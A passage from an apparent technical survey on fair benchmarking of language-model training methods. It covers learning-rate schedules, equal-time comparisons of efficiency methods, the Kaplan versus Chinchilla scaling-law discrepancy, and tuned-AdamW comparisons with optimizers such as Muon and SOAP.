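At that point the baseline has completed 75,000 steps, and its learning rate is still 25 percent of the peak. With cosine decay it would be at 15 percent, and with a schedule that decays only over the last tenth of the run, it would still be at the peak. If the baseline had been planned for 75,000 steps, its learning rate would have reached zero. The unfinished run has moved far enough, since its learning rates add up to 25 percent more than those of the complete 75,000-step schedule, but it hasn't had time to settle at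 a low learning rate.

The new method may still be better, but a fair comparison would use a baseline planned to end at 75 hours. That baseline's loss could be very close to the full run's, as in Dahl and colleagues' pair of AdamW runs.

Kaddour and colleagues therefore recommend giving each method a fixed budget, decaying the learning rate according to the fraction of that budget used, and measuring performance only at the end. If the budget is in hours and the decay is linear, each run's learning rate is half its peak after half the hours (ignoring warmup), however many steps the run has completed.

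Measuring a speedup this way may take several complete runs. To find how many steps a variant of Muon saves, *Spectral Allocation* (2026) trained the variant on complete schedules 70 and 90 percent as long as the baseline's. It then tried lengths in between until it found the length at which the variant matched the baseline, to within 0.5 percent of the baseline's length.

Warmup-stable-decay schedules reduce the compute needed to produce a finished checkpoint. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes producing one by copying the constant-rate run and lowering the learning rate only on the copy, so that the main run could continue. Averaging several checkpoints takes even less compute. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) reports that averages from a long run closely tracked a run with a shorter schedule, but that replacing decay entirely with averaging gave worse results.

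### Six methods under the same time budget

| Method | How it is meant to save computation |
|---|---|
| Layer stacking | Trains a shallow network first, then doubles its depth by copying its layers |
| Layer dropping | Skips randomly chosen layers, more often as training goes on |
| Selective backprop | Computes the loss on many examples, but the gradient mainly on those with high losses |
| RHO loss | Picks examples whose loss is far above that of a model trained on separate data, to avoid mislabeled text |
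| Lion | Updates parameters using only the sign of a running average of gradients |
| Sophia | Scales each update by an occasional estimate of the loss's curvature |

A budget in steps would be unfair here because the methods' steps take different amounts of time. Counting arithmetic operations leaves out delays such as memory access, and measured time varies with the machine and whatever else is running on it. Kaddour and colleagues instead used "reference system time":

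$$\text{reference system time} = \text{number of steps} \times \text{average time per step on a reference machine}$$

They averaged the time per step over 1,000 steps of each configuration on a reference machine, which had one RTX 3090 GPU for BERT and one A100 for T5. If a step takes 0.5 seconds on the reference machine, a 24-hour budget always means 172,800 steps, even if another computer completes them in 10 hours.

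Their BERT model had 120 million parameters. The other model, T5-Base, reads one text and writes another. Each had budgets of 6, 12 and 24 hours. After this pretraining, they fine-tuned the BERT models on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests. They tested T5 on Super-Natural-Instructions, which scores how closely written answers overlap with reference answers. These are the GLUE scores, with standard deviations over three seeds:

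| BERT on GLUE | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.1 ± 0.2 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 78.3 ± 1.1 |
| Layer stacking | 76.8 ± 0.8 | 78.4 ± 0.4 | 79.4 ± 0.2 |
| Layer dropping | 76.8 ± 0.3 | 78.1 ± 0.2 | 78.6 ± 0.1 |
| Selective backprop | 75.3 ± 0.6 | 76.6 ± 0.4 | 77.9 ± 0.3 |
| RHO loss | 75.7 ± 0.1 | 76.5 ± 1.3 | 77.8 ± 0.2 |
| Baseline, BF16 | 77.0 ± 0.3 | 77.8 ± 0.2 | 77.9 ± 0.3 |
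| Lion, BF16 | 62.0 ± 13.7 | 72.0 ± 0.5 | 71.4 ± 0.8 |
| Sophia, BF16 | 73.9 ± 1.3 | 71.1 ± 4.2 | 72.3 ± 3.8 |

BF16 is a number format that made Lion and Sophia more stable, so they have their own baseline. Kaddour and colleagues tested batch selection (selective backprop and RHO loss) only on BERT, which leaves four methods to compare with the baseline on T5:

| T5 on Super-Natural-Instructions | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |
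|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 34.2 ± 0.2 | 38.3 ± 0.4 | 39.5 ± 0.1 |
| Layer stacking | 38.9 ± 0.2 | 39.2 ± 0.1 | 38.9 ± 0.2 |
| Layer dropping | 31.5 ± 0.3 | 34.4 ± 0.8 | 38.0 ± 0.5 |
| Lion | 20.8 ± 1.1 | 30.7 ± 0.4 | 33.7 ± 0.0 |
| Sophia | 26.7 ± 0.8 | 31.5 ± 0.8 | 34.1 ± 1.1 |

The paper's summary that no method improves on the baseline's scores with a 24-hour budget is stronger than its GLUE table supports. Layer stacking leads there by 1.1 points, and the paper's appendix describes it as more accurate. With three seeds and such a variable baseline, a 95 percent confidence interval for the lead runs from about −1.5 to 3.7 points, so the experiment neither establishes a gain nor rules one out. On SuperGLUE, no method led the baseline by more than 0.1 points at 24 hours.

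The text also describes Lion and Sophia as performing about the same as the baseline on BERT. This is true on SuperGLUE, but on GLUE at 24 hours they trail it by 6.5 and 5.6 points. Lion's deficit is odd because its training loss matched the baseline's at some budgets. One possible reason is that the GLUE fine-tuning settings, which Kaddour and colleagues took from the recipe behind their AdamW baseline, do not suit models trained with another optimizer.

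Some early gains were real. On T5, layer stacking scored higher after 6 hours than the baseline did after 12, so it reached the baseline's 12-hour score more than twice as fast. Its lead was 0.9 points when both had trained for 12 hours, and it was 0.6 points behind at 24 hours. Its training loss was lower than the baseline's at every budget on both models, although the gap nearly closed by 24 hours. Layer stacking is useful to someone with only a few hours of computing time.

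The time spent choosing examples doesn't fully explain the failure of batch selection. Kaddour and colleagues repeated a 12-hour BERT comparison without counting that time, so that every method took the same number of steps. In real time, selective backprop took about 1.7 times as long as the baseline, and RHO loss took 5.3 times as long. RHO loss had a slightly lower validation loss than the baseline, 2.19 against 2.21, but its GLUE score was 0.6 points lower. Selective backprop's GLUE score was 0.1 points higher than the baseline's. Sophia didn't show a speedup on BERT even when the time spent on its curvature estimates wasn't counted.

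Layer dropping seems to reduce overfitting, a benefit that its developers mistook for faster training. They had trained for 186 passes through a small dataset, while Kaddour and colleagues never repeated any text in their main experiments. When Kaddour's group cut the dataset so that training took about 180 passes, the baseline began to overfit, and layer dropping prevented this. Like LARS in the large-batch experiments, layer dropping may work mainly as a regularizer.

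### Limits of the re-run

The experiments used one GPU, models much smaller than current ones, and at most 24 hours of training, so they can't show what happens in runs that last weeks. Kaddour and colleagues argue that their models were nearly as good as the published ones (39.5 against 41.0 for T5), and that an efficient method should work on small compute budgets in particular.

The search ranges are a more specific weakness because this time the baseline had the advantage of settings from earlier recipes for training on a single GPU, one of them designed for a single day of training. For Lion on BERT, the search covered learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.0007 and weight decay from 0.03 to 0.1. The highest value of each worked best, so better ones may lie outside the range. For Sophia, the lowest limit tried on update size worked best on both BERT and T5, and two other settings stayed at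 the values its developers had suggested. The results are good evidence against using Lion and Sophia as drop-in replacements with modest tuning, but weaker evidence about how well they can perform.

### Layer stacking in larger models

Of these methods, layer stacking most deserved another test. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), which cites the debate that Kaddour and colleagues started, applied it to a model with 7 billion parameters. The stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach a loss that the baseline reached with 300 billion, a token speedup of 1.55.

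Neither run had finished its cosine schedule. The developers had planned very long runs and trained until more urgent jobs interrupted them. If both runs followed the same plan, the stacked model had the higher learning rate when it matched the baseline's loss, so the comparison doesn't have the usual bias against the baseline. But it doesn't show what loss either model would have reached by the end of its schedule. For a 410-million-parameter model, the speedup fell from 1.53 at 400 billion tokens to 1.31 at 700 billion, so here too the benefit shrank with longer training.

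*InfiX-V1* (2026) provides the missing comparison of finished runs. Its developers trained a series of models from scratch and by stacking, and started a separate decay run at each of several token budgets. They fitted the final losses to the computation used, $C$, including the computation spent before stacking:

$$L_{\text{scratch}} = 2.426\, C^{-0.0597}, \qquad L_{\text{stacked}} = 2.394\, C^{-0.0597}$$

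The stacked model needs $(2.394/2.426)^{1/0.0597} \approx 0.80$ times as much computation as the baseline to reach the same loss, a 1.25-fold speedup, although the losses differ by only 1.3 percent. The fit gives both curves the same exponent, which assumes an equal saving at every budget, so it can't show whether the saving shrinks as the budget grows. Still, a gain remains after both models' learning rates have fully decayed, which makes layer stacking the best supported of the six methods.

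### Base learning rate and schedule shape

Even with a finished schedule, a baseline may have the wrong peak rate or the wrong shape of decay. Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, separated the two by writing the schedule as

$$\eta_t = \alpha\,\phi(t/T)$$

where $\alpha$ is the base learning rate and $\phi$ the shape. They searched eight families of shapes, including constant, cosine and curves through two adjustable points. For each family they sampled up to 3,600 shapes in the main search on an image classifier, and about 600 on a language model with 8 million parameters. They tried every shape at 16 base rates and retrained the most promising ones with 100 seeds. The image experiments alone took more than 10 million short runs.

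Once a schedule had warmup and decay, the base learning rate mattered far more than the schedule family. The constant family, which has no decay, did worst. The best schedules in another family had both warmup and decay, even though neither was built into that family. Naganuma and colleagues advise retuning the base learning rate for every new schedule shape, since a good shape can otherwise look bad.

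The choice of family still made a difference. On the image classifier, the best families had a training error of 6.3 to 6.4 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for ordinary cosine. On the language model, the best perplexities were 26.6 to 26.7, compared with 27.2 for cosine. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss differs by about 0.02, which is as large as some published gaps between optimizers. The language model result is less certain because its runs varied more.

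The best schedule shape also depends on other settings, such as weight decay. Stronger weight decay favored keeping the learning rate high for longer. When the image classifier was trained with a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, its error was 53.2 percent using the shape found for no weight decay and 40.6 percent using the shape found for 0.01. Two methods with different weight decay may therefore need different schedules.

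Naganuma and colleagues kept these runs to only 1,000 and 1,600 steps to make differences between schedules visible. Their ranking of schedule shapes may not hold on other tasks. Square-root decay was among the best families on their image classifier, but *Efficient Stagewise Pretraining via Progressive Subnetworks* (2024) found that a form of it trained a language model significantly worse than cosine decay did. That paper used the cosine version as its baseline, although using the weaker schedule, as an earlier paper had, would have made its own method look better.

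### Muon and AdamW at equal time

Muon's steps take longer than AdamW's, so comparing the two at equal step counts favors Muon. *AdamW or Muon?*, a blog post by lucaslingle, applied Kaddour and colleagues' method to a language model with 4.7 billion parameters. AdamW trained for 50,000 steps and Muon for 43,000, so both runs took about the same time, and both finished their learning-rate schedules. The post tested each optimizer at five learning rates, spaced by factors of two.

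Muon reached a best validation loss of 2.237 with 14 percent less data than AdamW, which reached 2.243. The difference of 0.006 is slightly smaller than the 0.0064 margin within which Wen and colleagues count a configuration as approximately optimal, and the post reports no repeated runs. A finer search of learning rates could change which optimizer has the lower loss.

An equal-time comparison can also hurt the new method if its learning rate hasn't finished decaying. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models with Muon and AdamW for 5,000 steps each, using a cosine schedule set by step count. Their equal-time comparison stopped when AdamW, the faster optimizer, finished. Muon processed only 38 and 47 percent as much text per second on the two models, so its learning rate was still at about 76 and 63 percent of its peak when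 AdamW's had fully decayed. AdamW's loss was lower by 3.6 percent on one model and 0.7 percent on the other, and the smaller lead could be due to chance. A Muon schedule planned for the time available might well have reversed that smaller lead.

On two image tasks, Muon also took more than twice as long per pass through the data as AdamW, but its test loss after equal training time was about 40 percent lower. Measuring Muon this early probably helped it, because it had made only 34 and 41 passes to AdamW's 100 and so had less opportunity to overfit. After Muon had also completed 100 passes, its test loss was only 12 and 26 percent lower than AdamW's.

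## Why two scaling laws disagreed about model size

An unfinished learning-rate schedule can distort a comparison between training methods. In 2022, researchers suggested that unfinished schedules had distorted a widely used rule for choosing the size of language models. The experiments behind the rule did have this flaw, but when others re-ran them two years later, correcting it changed the rule very little.

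### What a compute-optimal scaling law predicts

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so the computation $C$ depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For each budget $C$, some model size $N^*$ gives the lowest loss. A compute-optimal scaling law describes how this best size grows with the budget, usually as a power law:

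$$N^*(C) \propto C^{a}, \qquad D^*(C) \propto C^{1-a}$$

Researchers estimate the exponent $a$ by training many small models, finding the best size at each of several budgets and fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. They then extend the line to budgets so large that they can do only one run.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the exponent at 0.73. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated it in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla scaling: a replication attempt*, found problems in the fit behind the lowest figure, and their corrected fit gives 0.51. If the budget grows 100-fold, the two laws give very different advice:

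| | Exponent 0.73 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 29 times as large | 10 times as large |
| Training tokens | 3.5 times as many | 10 times as many |
| Tokens per parameter | About an eighth as many | Unchanged |

The older law influenced the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. The newer law calls for about 20 tokens per parameter. To test it, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

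That comparison is also confounded, because Chinchilla used AdamW instead of Adam, a peak learning rate 2.5 times as high and half the batch size. In a smaller, better-matched test, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 2.80 and 4.74 billion parameters, close to the sizes that the two laws recommend for $10^{21}$ operations. Both models had the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

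### The learning-rate explanation

Kaplan and colleagues gave most of their models the same schedule, with 3,000 steps of warmup, then a cosine decay that reached zero after 250,000 steps, or about 131 billion tokens. For smaller budgets, they used losses from partway through these runs. Hoffmann and colleagues objected that these mid-schedule losses are too high. This makes training on less data look less effective than it is. They argued that this error contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

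In tests by Hoffmann and colleagues, planning a cosine schedule for over 25 percent more steps than the run actually took clearly raised the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had found the choice of schedule mostly irrelevant, but their conclusion assumed that the learning rate finally decayed to almost zero, which didn't happen in the partial runs. They also acknowledged that they hadn't tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped before convergence.

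If an undecayed learning rate raises the loss of every model by the same amount at a given budget, the best model size stays the same. The exponent relating the best size to the budget changes only if the mismatched schedule shifts that size by a different factor at small budgets than at large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test whether this happens.

### Correcting one factor at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues ran that test in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two text datasets, and found the best size at 12 compute budgets, each double the last. The main results draw on over 900 training runs.

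Porian and colleagues began by reproducing the older law with Kaplan and colleagues' batch size, schedule and method of counting parameters. They aimed to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured directly. The better-known 0.73 includes a theoretical adjustment, because the original batch size was too large for small models. Porian and colleagues then corrected one suspected cause after another, keeping the earlier corrections in place except in the last row below, where they went back to a constant learning rate after warmup.

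| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb (95% interval) | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the older law | 0.864 | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.699 | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened | 0.603 | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 14 to 16 |

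The exponents are similar on both collections, which counts against another suggestion, that the two laws differed because of their training text.

The last layer turns the network's internal values into a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. It makes up most of a small model but little of a large one. Leaving it out, as Kaplan and colleagues did, shrinks the smallest model from 5.2 to 0.33 million parameters and the largest only from 902 to 826 million. Suppose that the best amount of data is always 20 tokens per parameter, so that the true exponent is 0.5. Between the smallest and largest models, size and data both grow 174-fold. Without the last layer, size appears to grow 2,495-fold, and the exponent becomes

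$$\frac{\log 2{,}495}{\log\,(2{,}495 \times 174)} \approx 0.60$$

The omission also makes small models seem to use less computation than they do. This wrongly favors them over larger models in comparisons at small budgets, which raises the exponent further.

The warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, 8 of the 16 models would finish training before it ended, so small models needed extra data just to get past it. Beyond that point, the best amount of data grew slowly with the compute budget, so the best model size grew quickly. Porian and colleagues shortened the warmup to one token per parameter.

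The optimizer settings were also unsuitable for small models. With a fixed batch of about 524,000 tokens, the smallest model would take fewer than 200 steps at 20 tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues searched for better settings in 642 runs on six of the smaller models and extrapolated the results to the rest. For the smallest model, they cut the batch to about 41,000 tokens and raised the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.013. They also raised AdamW's $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.99 to smooth the noisier gradients of small batches.

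This search could have biased the result toward the newer law, because every run in it used 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio under that law. Porian and colleagues used their existing runs to estimate the exponent under ideal tuning at every ratio. It changed by less than 0.032, moving further from the older law's value.

When corrections accumulate like this, the apparent effect of each can depend on the order, as with PPO's implementation details. In one more experiment, Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer settings but restored the long warmup and the old parameter count, and got an exponent of 0.717. Tuning the optimizer therefore lowers the exponent by 0.118 if it comes first and by 0.105 if it comes last, so the order hardly matters here. The exponent of 0.717 is also close to the adjusted 0.73, which suggests that Kaplan and colleagues had compensated for their batch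 size about correctly and that the other two errors remained.

### Why the decay mismatch was not the main cause

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run's length lowered the exponent by only 0.03, about a tenth of the total gap. The final setup matched the newer law without any decay, so Porian and colleagues conclude that careful decay is not essential to reproduce it. Their main experiments don't combine tuned settings with matched decay, so decay could still have a small effect on the exponent.

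Decaying the learning rate lowered the loss considerably, and by more at larger budgets. But the best runs at these budgets used at most 10 billion tokens, and by then the 131-billion-token schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent, so all the runs that determined the older law had a nearly constant rate. This probably raised the losses of competing models at each budget by similar amounts, leaving their order much the same. The long warmup and large batch had the greatest effect at small budgets, where correcting each one lowered the best loss by up to 0.5, and this changed the line's slope.

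Finding a mismatch, even a harmful one, doesn't show that it caused the disputed result. Settling that required changing the decay alone and measuring the exponent again. Hoffmann and colleagues' broader suspicion of the learning-rate schedule was partly right, because the schedule also includes warmup. However, their supporting experiment varied only the decay, and correcting the decay alone would probably still have left the exponent far above 0.5.

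The errors would not have shown up as a poor fit. On RefinedWeb, the power law explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the reproduction of the older law and 99.7 percent in the final version. Two of the errors also nearly cancelled out in the plot of the lowest loss against computation. Poor settings made the loss too high for a given amount of computation, while leaving the last layer out of the count made the computation look too small, so the faulty curve almost coincided with the corrected one.

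### Pearce and Song's parameter count

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found one of the same causes mainly by calculation. They started from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad a = \frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Pearce and Song rewrote the formula using the older parameter count, which excludes the embedding table that turns each token into a list of numbers. They simulated 20 models covering Kaplan and colleagues' range of sizes, from under a thousand parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a power law to the best ones. The exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. Data that follow the newer law can therefore produce the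 older one when the models are small and their parameters are counted the older way.

The exponent in the rewritten relationship changes with model size, so it isn't really a power law. With the corrected constants, their formula gives a local exponent of 0.76 for the tiniest models, rising to almost 1 at about 2 million parameters and falling to 0.51 for very large models. A line fitted to small models will therefore overestimate how fast the best size grows at larger scales.

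Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total:

| Parameters counted | Learning rate | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| All | Best for each model, constant | 0.49 |
| Without embeddings | Best for each model, constant | 0.74 |
| All | 0.001 for every model, constant | 0.58 |
| All | Best for each model, one cosine schedule | 0.46 |
| All | Best for each model, six cosine schedules of different lengths | 0.49 |

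Changing only how parameters were counted moved the exponent by 0.25. Using several cosine schedules instead of one raised it by 0.03, although Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation predicts a fall. The comparison used five tiny models and had no error margins, so a difference of 0.03 means little, but it does not support that explanation.

The two accounts agree more than their wording suggests. Porian and colleagues add back the last layer, and Pearce and Song add back the embeddings. These corrections are nearly identical because the last layer and the embeddings are the same size, and Kaplan and colleagues' models used a single table for both. Both studies also found that a constant learning rate is sufficient if it is well tuned.

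Pearce and Song call the count the primary cause, but in Porian and colleagues' RefinedWeb experiments it accounts for 0.13 of a total change of 0.34, while warmup and optimizer tuning account for about 0.10 each. One reason for the difference is that Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, which already includes the batch-size adjustment, while Porian and colleagues set out to explain 0.88. These different starting values don't settle the role of warmup, since Pearce and Song's simulation reaches 0.74 without it. Porian and colleagues have the stronger evidence about warmup because they changed it by itself and used about a thousand times as much computation as Pearce and Song, roughly the amount used in the original study.

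### Work since 2024

An exponent near 0.5 has held up in later analyses. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fits their 245 data points worse than a neural network trained to predict the losses, but the model sizes that the network predicts are best agree fairly well with the formula's exponent of 0.513. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that which parameter count is used hardly affects Chinchilla's main conclusions. This is compatible with Pearce and Song's account, because most of the models behind those conclusions had over 500 million parameters, and embeddings make up a small part of models that large.

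For small models, the evidence on counting is mixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) tried six ways of counting and concluded that the choice matters little compared with other factors, because each gave a reasonable law, though the older law had also looked reasonable. The paper also found a recognizable law without learning-rate decay, but decay improved its predictions for larger runs. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) reports that leaving out embeddings changes the law substantially. Its closest match to Hoffmann and colleagues' law came from using one fixed learning rate for all models, so agreement with that law doesn't prove that a study tuned its models well.

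Researchers are still revising the fitting methods. The second of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic biases in that fit. Porian and colleagues interpolated between the losses instead of fitting a parabola. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the two original laws into a new formula.

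*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) credits Porian and colleagues' three corrections with resolving the disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes it to Kaplan and colleagues' extrapolating from early training rather than from converged runs. But Hoffmann and colleagues agreed with Kaplan's group that the best use of a fixed compute budget is to stop before convergence, so stopping early can't by itself explain why the two laws differed.

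## New language-model optimizers against a tuned AdamW

Poor optimizer settings explained part of the dispute over scaling laws. They distort comparisons even more when the optimizer itself is under study, because a badly chosen learning rate can slow training with AdamW by more than a new optimizer speeds it up. Several papers have reported optimizers that train language models 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues (2025, revised October 2026) traced most of these claims to weak baselines and repeated the comparison after tuning every optimizer.

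### A learning rate inherited from GPT-3

Many of the papers took their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe, which has a peak learning rate of 0.0006. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in this recipe, AdamW trained a model with about 100 million parameters to the same loss in as little as half the steps. A new optimizer no better than a tuned AdamW could therefore have shown a twofold speedup over the old recipe. In their full search on a model with 130 million parameters, AdamW did best at a learning rate of 0.008, about 13 times GPT-3's.

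The table lists the claimed speedups and what Wen and colleagues found about the comparisons behind them. Most of the speedups are measured in training steps, which gives the same ratio as measuring in tokens if both optimizers use the same batch size.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | AdamW baseline or setup |
|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | Peak learning rate no higher than 0.0006 |
| MARS | 2 | Similar to Sophia's |
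| Cautious AdamW | 2 | Similar to Sophia's |
| SOAP | 1.4 | Tuned separately |
| Muon, as tested by Moonshot AI | 2 | Rates of 0.0008 to 0.0009 for models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters |
| SWAN and DION | 2 to 3 | Short runs, with fewer than 20 tokens per parameter |
| SPlus | 2 | Constant learning rate |

Sophia's developers tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their baseline was still weak because their software didn't fully shuffle the training text. This made high learning rates unstable, so the best rate they found was much lower than it would have been with proper shuffling. In Wen and colleagues' setup, Sophia gave no significant speedup on models with under 500 million parameters, much as Kaddour and colleagues had found on BERT.

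The first version of the MARS paper itself reported that AdamW improved significantly at a learning rate of 0.003. Muon's published speedups vary a lot. Its original developers measured 1.3x, Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, measured 2x, and Essential AI later measured 1.1x to 1.2x.

### Three phases of tuning

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each size on 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, which is one to eight times the amount recommended by Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. They tuned in three phases because a full search at every size would have taken too much compute.

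In the first phase, they searched one hyperparameter at a time while holding the others at their best values so far. For AdamW, the search covered the learning rate, weight decay, warmup, batch size, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, $\epsilon$ and the limit on gradient size. They adopted a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003 and repeated the search until nothing improved. They did this for the three smaller models at 20 tokens per parameter and for the smallest model at the three higher ratios.

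One of these searches shows how much settings other than the learning rate can matter. The search on the 300-million-parameter model began with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.008 and a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warmup lowered the loss to 3.282, and halving the batch size then lowered it to 3.263. Together, these changes reduced the loss by 0.035, almost as much as the 0.040 by which Muon beat tuned AdamW on the same model and amount of data.

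The second phase covered the remaining combinations of the three smaller model sizes and four data ratios, but tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted between settings. It excluded any hyperparameter for which a single value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in every first-phase setting. This left four hyperparameters to tune for AdamW (learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size) and only the learning rate for Muon.

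For the third phase, Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to the best value $h$ of each remaining hyperparameter in the 12 combinations of model size $N$ and tokens $D$:

$$h(N, D) = \alpha N^{-A} D^{-B} + \beta$$

They used the formula to choose settings for the largest model. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. The formula may have worked less well for SOAP. At the same size and ratio, SOAP's final loss was 0.035 higher than AdamW's, although SOAP was ahead in all three longer runs.

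### Speedups that shrink with model size

AdamW rescales the update to each entry of a weight matrix separately, whereas Muon and SOAP use the matrix as a whole. Muon takes the momentum matrix, with singular value decomposition $M = U\Sigma V^\top$, and steps approximately along $UV^\top$, which gives every singular direction equal strength. SOAP rotates the gradient into coordinates in which its rows and columns are nearly uncorrelated, applies Adam's rescaling there and rotates the result back.

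After tuning, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in tokens. Muon, SOAP and two other matrix-based optimizers, Kron and Scion, led on the smaller models, a pattern that also appears in AlgoPerf's rankings. Optimizers that treat each parameter separately, including MARS and Cautious AdamW, averaged less than 1.2. These are the final losses at 160 tokens per parameter, including those of AdamW with Nesterov momentum:

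| Parameters | AdamW | Nesterov AdamW | Muon | SOAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.262 | 3.251 | 3.240 | 3.240 |
| 300 million | 3.043 | 3.039 | 3.032 | 3.030 |
| 520 million | 2.913 | 2.907 | 2.900 | 2.899 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.752 | 2.749 | 2.748 | 2.749 |

Muon's lead over AdamW in loss falls from 0.022 on the smallest model to 0.004 on the largest. On a curve through AdamW's four losses at 1.2 billion parameters, that 0.004 corresponds to a token speedup of 1.10, in line with the roughly 1.1 that Wen and colleagues report. If better settings lowered AdamW's loss by another 0.003, the speedup would fall to 1.02, and if they lowered Muon's by the same amount, it would rise to 1.19. On ten downstream tests, the largest AdamW model averaged 67.15 percent and the largest Muon model 66.98, so Muon's lower loss brought no visible benefit there.

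A token speedup of 1.1 may also save no time, because matrix-based optimizers need extra computation at each step. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which good implementations kept this overhead below 10 percent, but an overhead close to that limit would cancel nearly all of the gain.

Weight decay could explain part of the decline. AdamW's best coefficient at 1.2 billion parameters was 0.2, and in the full search at 20 tokens per parameter, lowering it to 0.1 raised the loss from 2.905 to 2.916. Muon's coefficient stayed at 0.1 because its search had dropped weight decay under a tolerance of 0.0064, which is larger than Muon's final lead of 0.004. Muon may therefore have needed stronger decay on the largest model too, but the listed runs at that size don't test this.

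Three of the same researchers later linked the shrinking gains to the use of a constant weight-decay coefficient, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026). Under weight decay, the length of a weight matrix settles at a level that depends only on the hyperparameters, and this level determines how fast the matrix's direction changes. Their method, Hyperball, removes weight decay and holds the lengths of both the matrices and their updates constant. Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent faster, measured in training tokens, than baselines with weight decay on models with up to 1.2 billion parameters.

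*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) likewise attributes consistent gains to better rules for transferring hyperparameters from small models to large ones. Such remedies also need to be compared with tuned baselines. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) found that most of the reported gain from another change to Muon's weight decay disappeared after both the modified method and its baseline were tuned.

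Wen and colleagues also fitted a scaling law to each optimizer's losses, and the fits predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Putting these values into their formulas gives a loss of 2.571 for AdamW and 2.573 for Muon. The difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit, even within the range of the data (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). The fits therefore can't establish which optimizer would reach a lower loss at that size.

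### Shared settings and crossing loss curves

Wen and colleagues' results also show why copying AdamW's settings to other optimizers is unfair. Lion's best weight decay coefficient was about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. Kron's was also high, probably because its learning rate was low. In long runs on the 300-million-parameter model, Kron did best with a learning rate of 0.0005 and a coefficient of 0.7, and AdamW with 0.004 and 0.1. The product of the two settings determines the actual shrinkage per step, and it was 0.00035 for Kron and 0.0004 for AdamW. The best decay was therefore almost the same for both optimizers, but giving Kron AdamW's coefficient would have cut its decay to a seventh.

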